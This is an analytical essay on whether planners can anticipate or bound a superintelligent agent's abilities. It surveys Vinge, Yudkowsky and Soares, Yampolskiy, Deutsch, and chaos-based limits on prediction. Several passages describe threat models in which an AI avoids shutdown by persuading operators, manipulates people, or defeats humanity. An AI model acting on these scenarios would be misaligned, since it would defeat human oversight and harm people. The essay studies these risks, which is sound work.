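# Planning against more capable agents whose abilities cannot be anticipated

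## What it means to plan against abilities one cannot model

A more capable agent is one that achieves its aims better than the planner does across many kinds of task, including conflict with the planner. A planner facing such an agent may have no past conflicts to study, and the decisive move may be one that nobody on the planner's side has ever thought of. By contrast, an army that expects to fight a stronger army can count the enemy's guns and study its past campaigns.

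The planner cannot put off the question until it knows more. The other agent may not exist yet, or may exist unnoticed, and several of the choices that most affect the outcome come before it appears: what to build, what to connect to it, and how much to reveal about oneself. Waiting is a good choice only if the planner will still be able to respond once the agent's abilities are plain, and people who study the problem disagree about whether it will.

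### Existence, aims and abilities

The planner may not know whether the other agent exists or will exist, what it wants, or what it can do, and can be ignorant of one of these without being ignorant of the others. Someone playing against a chess program knows that it exists and will try to win, and is uncertain only about what it can do with its pieces. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend), gives an example where the purpose is unknown instead. Explorers who found a giant alien machine might infer from its metal pipes and superconducting cables that its builders were engineers of more than human intelligence, and still have no idea what the machine was for.

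This kind of planning is peculiar because the planner does not know what the other side can do. A planner unsure only of the other side's motives can assume the worst and take precautions, but one unsure of its abilities does not know which precautions would work. Participants in the debate therefore mostly accept that the agent exists and may be hostile, at least in the limited sense that its aims conflict with the planner's, and ask what anyone can say about its abilities.

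### Cognitive uncontainability

The AI literature's term for this condition comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's short article *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). An agent is cognitively uncontainable in a domain when the planner cannot hold all of the agent's possible strategies in mind, and so cannot predict precisely what the agent can and cannot do there. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on both the planner and the domain, and the article's examples vary both.

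In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies, because the human can play perfectly too. Extra intelligence doesn't help when the game is so small that both sides can search it to the end.

Whether an opponent can contain an agent depends on the domain. A novice playing one of the strongest chess programs cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, so the program is uncontainable there. But the same novice can easily contain it in the wider world, because he knows it will not reach out and overturn the table.

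An eleventh-century householder who wants a cooler house would understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, even if he had not thought of it himself. But he would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone explained the machine or ran it for him. He lacks the facts needed to see why it would work, such as that a fluid absorbs heat as it evaporates and releases it when a compressor forces it back into a liquid. Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for cases like this, where an agent knows facts that the planner lacks and can use them to build a strategy that the planner would not recognise as a winning one, even on seeing it in advance.

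The chess novice may not see why a sacrifice works, but unlike the householder, he knows every rule he would need to work it out. In the strong form, the planner does not know some of the rules. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* concludes that the planner may then be unable to set any low limit on how well the agent could do, and compares the planner to someone in the tenth century trying to set an upper limit on twentieth-century technology. The comparison illustrates the danger but does not establish how closely people today resemble that tenth-century forecaster. That depends on how many of the relevant rules are still undiscovered, which is one of the main points in dispute.

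The standard argument that a more capable agent is uncontainable is named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who proposed a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. His editor, John Campbell, turned it down: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as it does by making whatever move you predicted it would make in your position. So if it plays better than you do, there must be some moves you cannot predict. You can still be confident about who will win, and the case for expecting defeat starts from that confidence.

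Superior ability is the classic source of such unpredictability, but a less competent agent can be unpredictable too. An AI may search a part of the space of strategies that humans handle badly and find something surprising there, while being worse than a human at nearly everything else. Yudkowsky thinks that most anecdotes about algorithms doing unexpected things are of this sort. In one well-known case, an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random variations on a design and keeps the ones that score best, was supposed to produce a clock circuit and instead produced a circuit whose transistors worked as a radio. Nobody would call the algorithm cleverer than the engineers who ran it. Surprising behavior is therefore weak evidence that an agent is more capable, and an AI well below human competence may still do things its overseers failed to plan for.

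### Rich domains

Playing noughts and crosses and cooling a house differ in what the literature calls richness. *Rich domain*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, defines a domain as rich, relative to the planner's own intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its options are too numerous and irregular for the planner to find all the best strategies, and its known mechanics do not let the planner easily rule out an event or set a limit on what an agent could bring about.

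The entry also lists domains in order, from noughts and crosses as pure logic through chess and Go to the human brain, the Internet and the real world. Noughts and crosses appears again above Go, this time as a game played in the real world, because a real game involves an opponent, a room and hardware. A player confined to the nine squares can only draw, but a machine would have other options if it could make its own circuits act as a radio, get onto the Internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent.

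Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to gain an advantage in chess other than by making better moves. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with sweets, drug him, swap pieces while he is looking away, pay off the referees, or tamper with the cameras so that he seems to have cheated. These tricks are all known, and any tournament organiser could guard against most of them. But they show how quickly the options multiply once a player looks beyond the board, and there is little reason to think the list is complete.

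A domain needs more than a large number of options to be rich. According to Arbital, more computing power must also keep yielding better solutions. Guessing a long random password requires an enormous search, but wrong guesses bring the guesser no closer, so a more capable agent might do no better than a person. Although everything in the physical world affects everything else, not all of it is controllable. A pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the Moon, but an AI could hardly use the pebble to steer anything there. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work (there is no general agreement that one exists). Arbital's fairly modest claim is that people should give at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable, unless its options are about as narrow as reporting whether a mathematical statement has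 a proof. Arbital stipulates this figure to make "almost all" precise and does not base it on measurement.

### Unknown unknowns and deep uncertainty

Risk analysts have older terms for gaps of this kind. A known unknown is a possibility that the planner has thought of but cannot assess, and an unknown unknown is one that the planner has not thought of. American officers and defence contractors were using these phrases by the late 1960s, and Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld made them famous at a press briefing in 2002.

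*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) applies both terms to AI systems. Its example of a known unknown is a sudden jump in capabilities. Past trends give assessors reason to expect one but don't show what form it will take. The paper describes unknown unknowns only in general terms, as failures that arise from a combination of factors nobody anticipated, because a failure that could be named in advance would no longer qualify. Specific examples are easier to give in hindsight, and a common one from aviation is metal fatigue, which brought down several de Havilland Comet airliners in the 1950s.

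Unlike metal fatigue in an aircraft, an AI system can search for weak points. Wisakanto and colleagues observe that it can discover and exploit ways of failing that its assessors never listed. This affects how much weight a planner should give to the gaps in its list, because an agent searching for loopholes may soon find one that an accident would hit only once in a million years.

Deep uncertainty is a broader condition that can arise without an opponent. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, defines it as a situation in which experts or the people with a stake in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are, or how to value the possible outcomes. Climate change is the standard example, because specialists dispute whether anyone can responsibly attach probabilities to scenarios of future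 emissions. Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. In milder cases, analysts can describe many plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is. In severe cases, they know little more than that they do not know. A planner facing a strongly uncontainable agent is close to the severe end, because the future that matters may be missing from every list the planner can draw up.

### The outside context problem

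The best-known literary statement of the problem is in *Excession*, a 1996 novel by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. The Culture, a rich interstellar society in which immensely capable machine minds look after everyone else, finds a black sphere that seems older than the universe and resists every attempt to probe it. Banks calls such a thing an outside context problem, meaning one that a society does not consider until it happens, and perhaps could not have considered. Most civilisations in the novel meet such a problem only once, because it usually destroys them. Banks gives the example of a tribe that has tamed a fertile island and subdued its neighbours. An iron steamship then enters the bay, and men with guns announce that the islanders are now subjects of an emperor.

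Eruditorum Press' *Cultural Marxism 5*, an essay on the novel, calls the phrase arguably the most enduring contribution of Banks's Culture books to the wider culture. It adds that stories about contact between unequal civilisations nearly always take the stronger side's point of view, but Banks's story about the islanders does not. The idea came partly from the computer game *Civilization*. In an interview quoted in Reactor's *On Iain M. Banks and the Video Game that Inspired Excession* (2015), Banks recalled playing the game and seeing a battleship steam in among his wooden sailing ships. The game is a milder case than the novel because its players know that battleships are possible.

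An outside context problem is a broader idea than cognitive uncontainability. The islanders did not know that the emperor existed, what he wanted, or what his guns could do, so they lacked all three kinds of knowledge. The problem also need not be an agent. In SFFWorld's *Interview with Iain M. Banks*, the interviewer asked Banks where humanity's next outside context problem would come from. He suggested a comet strike, the Internet becoming sentient, or a bruising encounter with aliens, then said it would almost certainly be "none of the above".

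### Two settings and four views

Two of the guesses in that interview, future AI and contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation, are the settings in which people now seriously debate the problem. *The Problem*, an essay on the danger of AI that outstrips humanity, describes artificial superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, and expects it to follow quickly once AI matches the generality of human intelligence. Planners would be building this AI themselves, so they could test early versions, restrict what it can access, or decide not to build it. An alien civilisation, if one exists, would already have its abilities, leaving planners with choices such as whether to send signals into space.

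People who have thought about this problem tend towards one of four views. Some expect that a sufficiently capable agent would win, and that its opponents could foresee this but could not imagine how. Others hold that some limits apply to every agent, and that a planner can use them to put bounds on abilities it cannot list. *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) argues for such limits from how fast tiny errors grow when a ball bounces. Sceptics reply to the first group that no observation could test a claim about unimaginable abilities. Analysts of deep uncertainty maintain that a planner can do well without a list of threats by choosing measures that work tolerably across many possible futures.

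## The case for expecting defeat by means we cannot list

The best-known recent statement of this case is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it.

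Yudkowsky and Soares are much less sure how that would happen. The second part of their book tells a story in which an AI causes human extinction, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, explains that the story isn't a prediction. Each step may seem plausible, but the chance that all of them happen quickly becomes very small as the steps add up. They trust the ending more than the plot because they think many different paths lead to it.

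Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A planner can often predict that a stronger player will win without being able to predict the moves.
2. The physical world is a rich domain, and people do not know all its rules, so a more capable agent will probably find options there that nobody has thought of.
3. When a planner blocks one route, others remain, and an agent that searches well will find the best of them.
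4. A planner's failure to imagine a successful attack is therefore only weak evidence that none exists.

Supporters of this argument conclude that if the agent's aims conflict with ours, we should expect to lose, probably by means nobody had listed. They often compare our position to that of chimpanzees relative to humans, or cite the Spanish conquest of the Americas, but the argument does not depend on these comparisons.

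### Predicting the win without the moves

Vinge's point about copying Deep Blue explains why a better player's moves are unpredictable, but not why an observer can still be confident of the result. Arbital explains that with an imaginary chess program.

Suppose a novice playing chess against Deep Blue has to assign a probability to each move it might make next. If he knows almost nothing about chess and there are 20 legal moves, he can honestly give each one 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, chooses its moves by drawing at random from the novice's probabilities. On every turn, he assigns the same probabilities to both programs' next moves. Yet he expects Deep Blue to beat him easily, while he has a decent chance against RandomBlue.

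His confidence about the result therefore can't come from his beliefs about individual moves. It comes from knowing how Deep Blue chooses: it estimates how good each move is for its chances of winning and plays the one with the highest estimate. (With unlimited computing power, the novice could follow every line of play to its end, and there would be no gap between what he knew about the moves and what he knew about the result.)

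A surprising move should also shift his expectations in opposite directions depending on which program plays it. If he expects Deep Blue to play *x* and it plays *z*, he learns that EU(*z*) > EU(*x*), where EU is Deep Blue's estimate of a move's expected value. He may have overrated *x*, but Deep Blue also rated *z* above every other move, so *z* is probably better than he realised, and he should lower his hopes. If RandomBlue plays the same unlikely move, the move is probably a blunder.

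According to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, chess masters could once explain a computer's moves in psychological terms, but this stopped working as the programs improved. A master trying to guess a modern program's next move can do no better than ask which move will lead to a win. He would make the same guess about a time machine that checked the future and picked a winning move.

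The Elo rating system predicts the results of chess games without predicting the moves. A player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), counting a win as one and a draw as a half. A lead of 400 points gives about 0.91, whatever opening the players choose. But Elo ratings are calculated from past games, and there is no similar record for a superintelligence against humanity because nobody has built one. Anyone who predicts that it would win needs some other reason to think its advantage would be large.

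### Yampolskiy's proof

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned Vinge's point into a proof by contradiction. The claim that Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets out to prove is that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its objectives, even if they know its ultimate goals. The proof has five steps:

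1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. Someone who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. This is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.

The third step is the weakest, because it matters how the person makes the predictions. In a comment on Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, a reader points out that someone could in theory work through all of Deep Blue's computations on paper. This would take an extremely long time, but the person would predict every move correctly without becoming a good chess player in the ordinary sense. Arbital's own version of the principle allows for this by covering only predictions made "without machine aid". It also excludes domains simple enough for perfect play, such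 as noughts and crosses.

Yampolskiy's proof includes neither restriction. With both added, the conclusion is reasonable but narrower: an unaided person cannot predict every decision of a more intelligent agent in a domain too complicated for perfect play. That person may still predict many of them, as a chess novice can often see that a program will recapture a queen. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance, and that people can typically predict a system's overall behaviour without knowing the intermediate steps.

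The proof therefore does not show that a superintelligence would win a conflict, or that its abilities would be unlimited. An engineer who cannot predict a chess program's next move can still know from its code that it will never move a bishop like a knight. Nor does the proof support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, because a guarantee about outcomes would not require predicting every action. He also quotes an argument by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design.

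Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general method for deciding whether an arbitrary program will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to programs of any ability, so we can learn little from it about what changes when an agent becomes more capable. It also doesn't prevent engineers from proving things about a particular program.

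Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has doubted that even the large-scale future would be unpredictable. In a comment on Vinge that Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would start to colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He expected that multiple competing agents would behave in some ways as economic theory predicts. He also suggested that people could forecast the general shape of the world from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, since it would have the power to rearrange matter to suit those values. These predictions concern outcomes, so they are compatible with the proof. They would not help a defender much, because foreseeing the expansion does not show how to stop it.

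### Rules we do not know

Yampolskiy quotes two reasons from Arbital for expecting a more capable agent to know useful facts that its opponents don't. The first is that some domains are clearly only partly explored. Human psychology, for example, is complicated and poorly understood, and the ways people have found to exploit it were often surprising. The second is that people in the tenth century did not know the true laws of the universe, and it would be odd if ours were the first generation that did. This historical argument is more persuasive about psychology or biology than about basic chemistry, whose rules people have tested very thoroughly.

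Yudkowsky and Soares can make much of their case without appealing to undiscovered laws of nature. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the book's online supplement, they grant that a scientist in 1850 would have found it very hard to guess many of the next century's inventions, but would not have been "totally helpless". Their main example of successful foresight is a 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman. Allowing 100 atoms for each bit of information, Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit into a cube about 0.125 millimetres (one two-hundredth of an inch) wide. The storage element of a modern two-terabyte memory card is 0.6 millimetres on each side and holds about one fifty-seventh as much. Engineers have not reached the density Feynman calculated, but he was right about the direction of progress and roughly right about how far it could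 go.

Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument from biology. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a day, so tiny self-copying machines are clearly possible. The two authors also expect engineers to be able to improve on living things, because evolution can only reach designs through small changes that are each useful. The nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet in total, because no series of small useful changes would reroute it. Proteins also leave room for improvement, because the forces that hold most of them in their folded shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond.

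These examples are good evidence that physics allows much more than people can now build. They are weaker evidence about how quickly an AI could build it, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that something can be physically possible without engineers being able to do it. The examples also make the danger slightly easier to imagine, because a planner who has read about self-copying microscopic machines can list them as a threat without knowing how to make one. The claim that we would lose by means we cannot list still requires either a method that relies on unknown facts or a familiar method whose details defeat every precaution.

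### Blocking one route at a time

When designers forbid a capable agent to reach its goal in a particular way, the agent tends to turn to what Arbital calls the "nearest unblocked strategy". Suppose an AI would do better at its task if nobody switched it off, and its designers forbid it to tamper with the off switch. It may then try to persuade the operators never to use the switch. The designers can forbid that too, but while the AI keeps the same goal, it still has a reason to look for another way to stay on.

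Waiting for experiments is an obvious obstacle for an AI that wants to develop new technology. Yudkowsky and Soares concede part of this objection in *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* They compare the AI to someone whose shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse would cut the trip to an hour and twelve minutes, because he would still spend an hour in the shop.

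But they think a good reasoner could also spend less time building and testing. It might find the answer in data it already had, run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of one slow one, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. They cite the Human Genome Project as an example of ordinary people doing this. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion. Researchers finished two years early and $300 million under budget, having used better methods to map most of the genome in the last two years. That saving is real but small compared with what a sudden victory over humanity would require.

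Having many routes helps an attacker most when the routes fail for different reasons. If twenty independent routes each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. But if all twenty depend on the same step, such as getting a laboratory to make a certain molecule, and defenders can stop that step nine times out of ten, the total chance is at most 10%, however many variations the attacker thinks of. An AI that people catch on its first attempt also may not get a second. So Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence depends on there being many routes that no single precaution would close, and on the AI either succeeding on the first try or failing unnoticed.

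### Systems their designers cannot break

Security engineers reached a similar view of unimagined attacks without thinking about superintelligence. Their maxim, usually credited to the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, is that anyone can design a system he can't break. A designer who fails to break his own cipher can't tell from that failure alone whether the cipher is strong or he is a poor attacker. Cryptographers therefore rely on a design only after publishing it and letting other experts attack it for years.

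People cannot do the same with a defence against a superintelligence, because they have nobody of comparable ability to test it. If no human expert can find a way through, that shows the defence is good against human experts. The maxim takes away a reason for feeling safe, but it gives no evidence that an attack exists, since a cipher that its designer can't break may be one that nobody can break. This is partly why critics say the claim cannot be tested.

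Engineers usually respond by relying on fewer assumptions. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, a dialogue about computer security, gives the example of protecting a file of passwords. An ordinarily cautious designer might move the file to a part of the disk that is harder to read. A better designer worries about assuming that nobody can read the file at all, since the special code that guards it may have bugs. The standard solution is to store only a scrambled form of each password, which the computer can check but cannot easily turn back into the original. A thief who steals the file by a method the designer never imagined then gets much less out of it. This still assumes that the scrambling is hard to reverse, but it protects against many methods of theft without anyone having to list them.

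### What carries over from chess

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it was trying to win. An observer who knew only that it was very good at achieving its goals on a chessboard could not predict who would win, because its goal might be to lose or to make the game last as long as possible. He could predict only that it would probably achieve that goal. So when an agent's aim is unknown, the argument from chess supports only the weaker conclusion that the future will probably suit the agent, whether or not it suits us.

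Some predictions are still possible even then. Arbital notes that an observer may be surer of an agent's intermediate goals than of its final ones. An agent that is switched off will achieve very little, whatever it wants, and most projects go better with more energy and materials. Yampolskiy goes further, claiming that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same intermediate goals. If that is right, many agents with no interest in harming people would still have a reason to resist them.

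Chess also favors the better player unusually strongly, because both sides start with equal forces, see the whole board and know every rule, and no dice are involved. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, calls chess a poor model for this reason among others. It suggests that battles and elections belong to social systems too complex for anyone, however clever, to understand and control perfectly. This is a fair objection to the idea of an AI that foresees everything, but it is weaker if the AI only has to outdo opponents who don't understand those systems perfectly either.

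An advantage in skill decides nearly everything in chess and nothing in a coin toss. Arbital predicts that conflict with a strongly superhuman AI would be like chess in this respect. A superhuman Go player might win after giving the best human a two-stone start, and Arbital suggests that a sufficiently powerful AI might similarly defeat the world's combined armies with a protein synthesiser and a 72-hour lead. People can test the Go handicap on a board, but the military example is conjecture, and the comparison doesn't show how much skill would make up for a given shortage of resources.

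If "more capable" means "better at winning conflicts with us", then it is true by definition that a much more capable agent would probably win. The substantive question is whether an AI that surpasses people at research, planning and persuasion would also be better at winning conflicts with us, and by enough to overcome a poor starting position.

A more capable AI could defeat us without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* makes this point about one of the strongest chess programs. Stockfish can misjudge fortresses, positions where the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side cannot break, even when a beginner can see that the defence will hold. It still beats every human, because such positions are rare and opponents seldom get to use them. A weakness in an AI would help defenders only if they knew about it and could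 steer the conflict towards situations that expose it.

### Ability and conflicting aims

None of this shows that a superintelligence would be against us. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's book is strongest on ability. She agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us if it could do anything any human has done and carried out long-term plans without specifically preferring that we live happily. But she wishes Yudkowsky and Soares had done much more to spell out and defend their other assumptions.

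Yudkowsky's pessimism about the aims of future AI predates the book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes his post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly a joke, announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". The post began by declaring that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. The computer scientist Stuart Russell also worries mainly about aims, especially that machines will pursue a badly specified objective too well. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky that designers can avoid this by building machines that remain uncertain about what people want.

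The chance of losing to a superintelligence is the chance that its aims conflict with ours multiplied by the chance that it would win if they did. Someone who puts the first at 10% and the second at 95% should put the danger of losing at 9.5%, and better arguments about the superintelligence's ability could raise that figure to no more than 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think both chances are high, and they propose an international ban on building superintelligence.

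## The case that a more capable agent can still be understood and bounded

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have options that people can neither list nor rule out. Their critics answer that a planner can know a lot about an agent without such a list. Some say people could understand anything the agent does. Others argue that nature limits what any agent can predict, or point to defences that work against an attacker of any intelligence.

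### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. If he is right, no artificial or alien mind could have ideas permanently beyond us. In an interview titled *David Deutsch*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why he expects AI to be no more fundamentally intelligent than humans.

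Part of Deutsch's answer is that a machine with better hardware could differ from a brain only in speed and memory. The brain is Turing-complete, which means that with enough time and memory it could run any program that any computer can run. Deutsch thinks people could add both speed and memory. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people could use it to speed up their own thinking.

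Deutsch also considers whether some concepts might need a special kind of brain. The astrophysicist Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that any special part of a brain affects the rest only by sending electrical signals and changing chemical concentrations. An artificial part could do the same, so a person fitted with one would gain whatever ability the original provides.

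A thinking machine's original purpose need not limit what it can think about. Engineers built the early computer ENIAC to calculate artillery tables, but it could run other programs too. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* objects that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This is true, but it doesn't settle what people can understand.

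Time is a more serious problem for a defender, and Deutsch accepts that it matters. His example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Thirty cities allow about 4.4 × 10^30 round trips, and a computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly ten thousand times the age of the universe to finish. Programs that search more cleverly can solve a problem this size in moments. So one machine might find an answer today that another would never reach, even if both could in principle run the same programs.

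The eleventh-century householder could have learned how an air conditioner works, but perhaps only after a few years of physics lessons. A defender needs to understand an attack before it succeeds. An AI that thought a hundred times faster than people would do almost two years of thinking in a week. Borrowing its hardware to speed up our own thinking would help only if we could do it in time, and Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily.

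Deutsch's own examples show how much learning depends on circumstances. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin and has a brain capable of learning it, but he never will because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak. People can learn quickly when they must, but they first have to know what they need to learn.

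### Old theories and new minds

Vinge wrote in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) that the arrival of superhuman intelligence would be a point "where our old models must be discarded". This is a stronger claim than that people cannot predict a cleverer agent's moves. The economist Robin Hanson and the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam disagree with it. They think physics would still limit what a superhuman mind could build, and economics and game theory would still describe how it competed and bargained. Much of economics assumes only that agents have aims and limited means, whether or not they are human.

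Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up as the processors doing the thinking get faster. He compared this claim with economists' usual measures, such as growth in world output, and immediately saw problems with it. Vinge's summary of his position, quoted in Hanson's *Singularity* (1998), was milder than his essay. It predicted forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, so old theories could still explain some of what happens.

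Naam dislikes the word "singularity". In Gizmodo's *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity*, he points out that in mathematics it means a value going from finite to infinite, and in physics a breakdown of our equations at a black hole. An AI could be far more capable than people without causing either.

Game theory allows some exact predictions about agents of any intelligence. In one type of sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to him can do no better than bid that amount. The same is true of a superintelligence, so anyone who knew how much it valued the item could predict its bid. But the prediction assumes that it can't do better by some means other than bidding, such as bribing the auctioneer.

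Economic forecasts are usually less specific than this. In a later article on the economics of the singularity, Hanson predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, but he thought the published wording was too bold. His last draft had said only that a change just as dramatic "may" follow. A defender could not use even an accurate forecast of economic growth to predict which computer network an AI was about to enter. The laws of economics also don't protect the weaker side, because an agent that can take what it wants has less reason to trade.

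### Pinball and the limits of prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and so could calculate the whole future. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) explains why no physical agent could do this. The paper assumes a superintelligence with as much computing power and memory as the laws of physics permit, so any limit on it also applies to less intelligent agents.

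The argument relies on chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in measuring the present grows exponentially with time and soon becomes a large error in predicting the future. Weather simulations are useful for several days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

Heninger works through the mathematics on a simplified pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm, stand in a triangle with gaps *L* of 5 cm between them, and the ball bounces around without friction. Suppose two balls approach a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart:

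1. Because the disk is curved, the balls strike it at slightly different angles. Their paths afterwards diverge by an angle of at least 2*d*/*R*.
2. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disk, they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With Heninger's measurements, that is 5*d*.
3. Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five again, so after *N* bounces it is at least 5^*N* × *d*.

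An atom is about 10^−10 metres wide. If a player knows the ball's starting position to within that distance, the uncertainty after 12 bounces is 5^12 × 10^−10 metres, or about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so even though the geometry is simple, the player cannot tell whether the ball will hit the next disk, and thinking harder doesn't help.

Better measurement helps only a little. By the same formula, a camera that locates the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre lets a player predict about three bounces. Making it a million times more precise, down to the width of an atom, raises that to about eleven. Heninger argues that nobody could do better, because under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, measuring the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less exact. This limit is probably too strict, since the principle matters much less for an object as heavy as a steel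 ball. But even a starting error ten million times smaller than an atom would add only ten more bounces.

Heninger and Johnson think chaos may also limit how well an AI could manipulate people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows whether the brain as a whole does. If some human behaviour is unpredictable in principle, an AI would find it harder to keep precise, long-term control over anyone. It might still predict averages, just as a forecaster cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day next year but can say how much rain usually falls that month.

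### Steering without predicting

Heninger explains that expert pinball players avoid the disks by catching the ball with the flippers and sending it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. He concludes that an agent cannot perform consistently well where it cannot predict what will happen. Commenters on his post drew nearly the opposite lesson. One claimed that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and stop mainly because they are tired, so the twelve-bounce limit hardly affects their scores.

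An agent can also control a chaotic system by reacting quickly. The hot gas in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds without control, but fast machinery can correct small disturbances before they grow, without predicting where the gas would have gone a minute later. A pinball player who cared only about the score could steer the ball with a magnet, or open the machine and reprogram it.

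In the discussion of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, one commenter noted that an agent must stay in contact with a chaotic system to keep steering it, because once contact stops, small errors build up and the system drifts away from the agent's plan. If human minds work like this, someone under the influence of a weakly superintelligent AI might recover by spending time in the countryside without devices. Another commenter was less reassured, because people with ordinary abilities already manipulate others very well. Recovery may also come too late, for example if the victim has already handed over his passwords.

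### How far expertise could exceed ours

Chaos theory shows that some abilities have a ceiling, but it doesn't show how close people are to that ceiling. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala looked for an answer in research on human experts. He wrote before the current generation of AI, so his evidence comes mostly from people.

Experts develop good judgement where events follow stable patterns and mistakes quickly become obvious. Weather forecasters and chess masters have these conditions. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists mostly don't, and they tend to judge poorly. An AI, however intelligent, would have the same difficulty where there is no pattern to find. But the right theory can reveal patterns that people had missed. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists worked out how the atmosphere behaves.

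Sotala's best evidence that human performance falls short of what is possible comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. Its organisers used Brier scores, on which zero is perfect and random guessing earns 0.5. At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the others. A year later the superforecasters scored 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away. Most superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects.

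If some people can see three times as far ahead as others by thinking more carefully, an AI could probably see further still, because it would have more working memory and could follow many lines of enquiry at once. Sotala also sees no reason for the limit on prediction to lie just above human ability, since the size of our brains depends partly on the width of the birth canal and the energy they use. He concludes that prediction has real limits but that AI could still substantially exceed us.

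The same research gives some idea of the limits. Forecasts of political events are not much better than chance three to five years ahead. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whose work Sotala reviews, put warfare in the same category as poker, because luck matters a great deal in both but good decisions reliably improve the odds. On that view, a more capable agent would usually win a long war but could lose any particular battle.

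### The one-time pad

Some defences do not weaken as the attacker becomes more intelligent. The clearest example is the one-time pad, a cipher that adds a random key to a message, one letter at a time. The sender and recipient share the key in advance and use it only once.

Suppose a commander wants to send the message STAY. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, add each letter of the key to the corresponding letter of the message, and subtract 26 from any total above 25:

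| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter | Fourth letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
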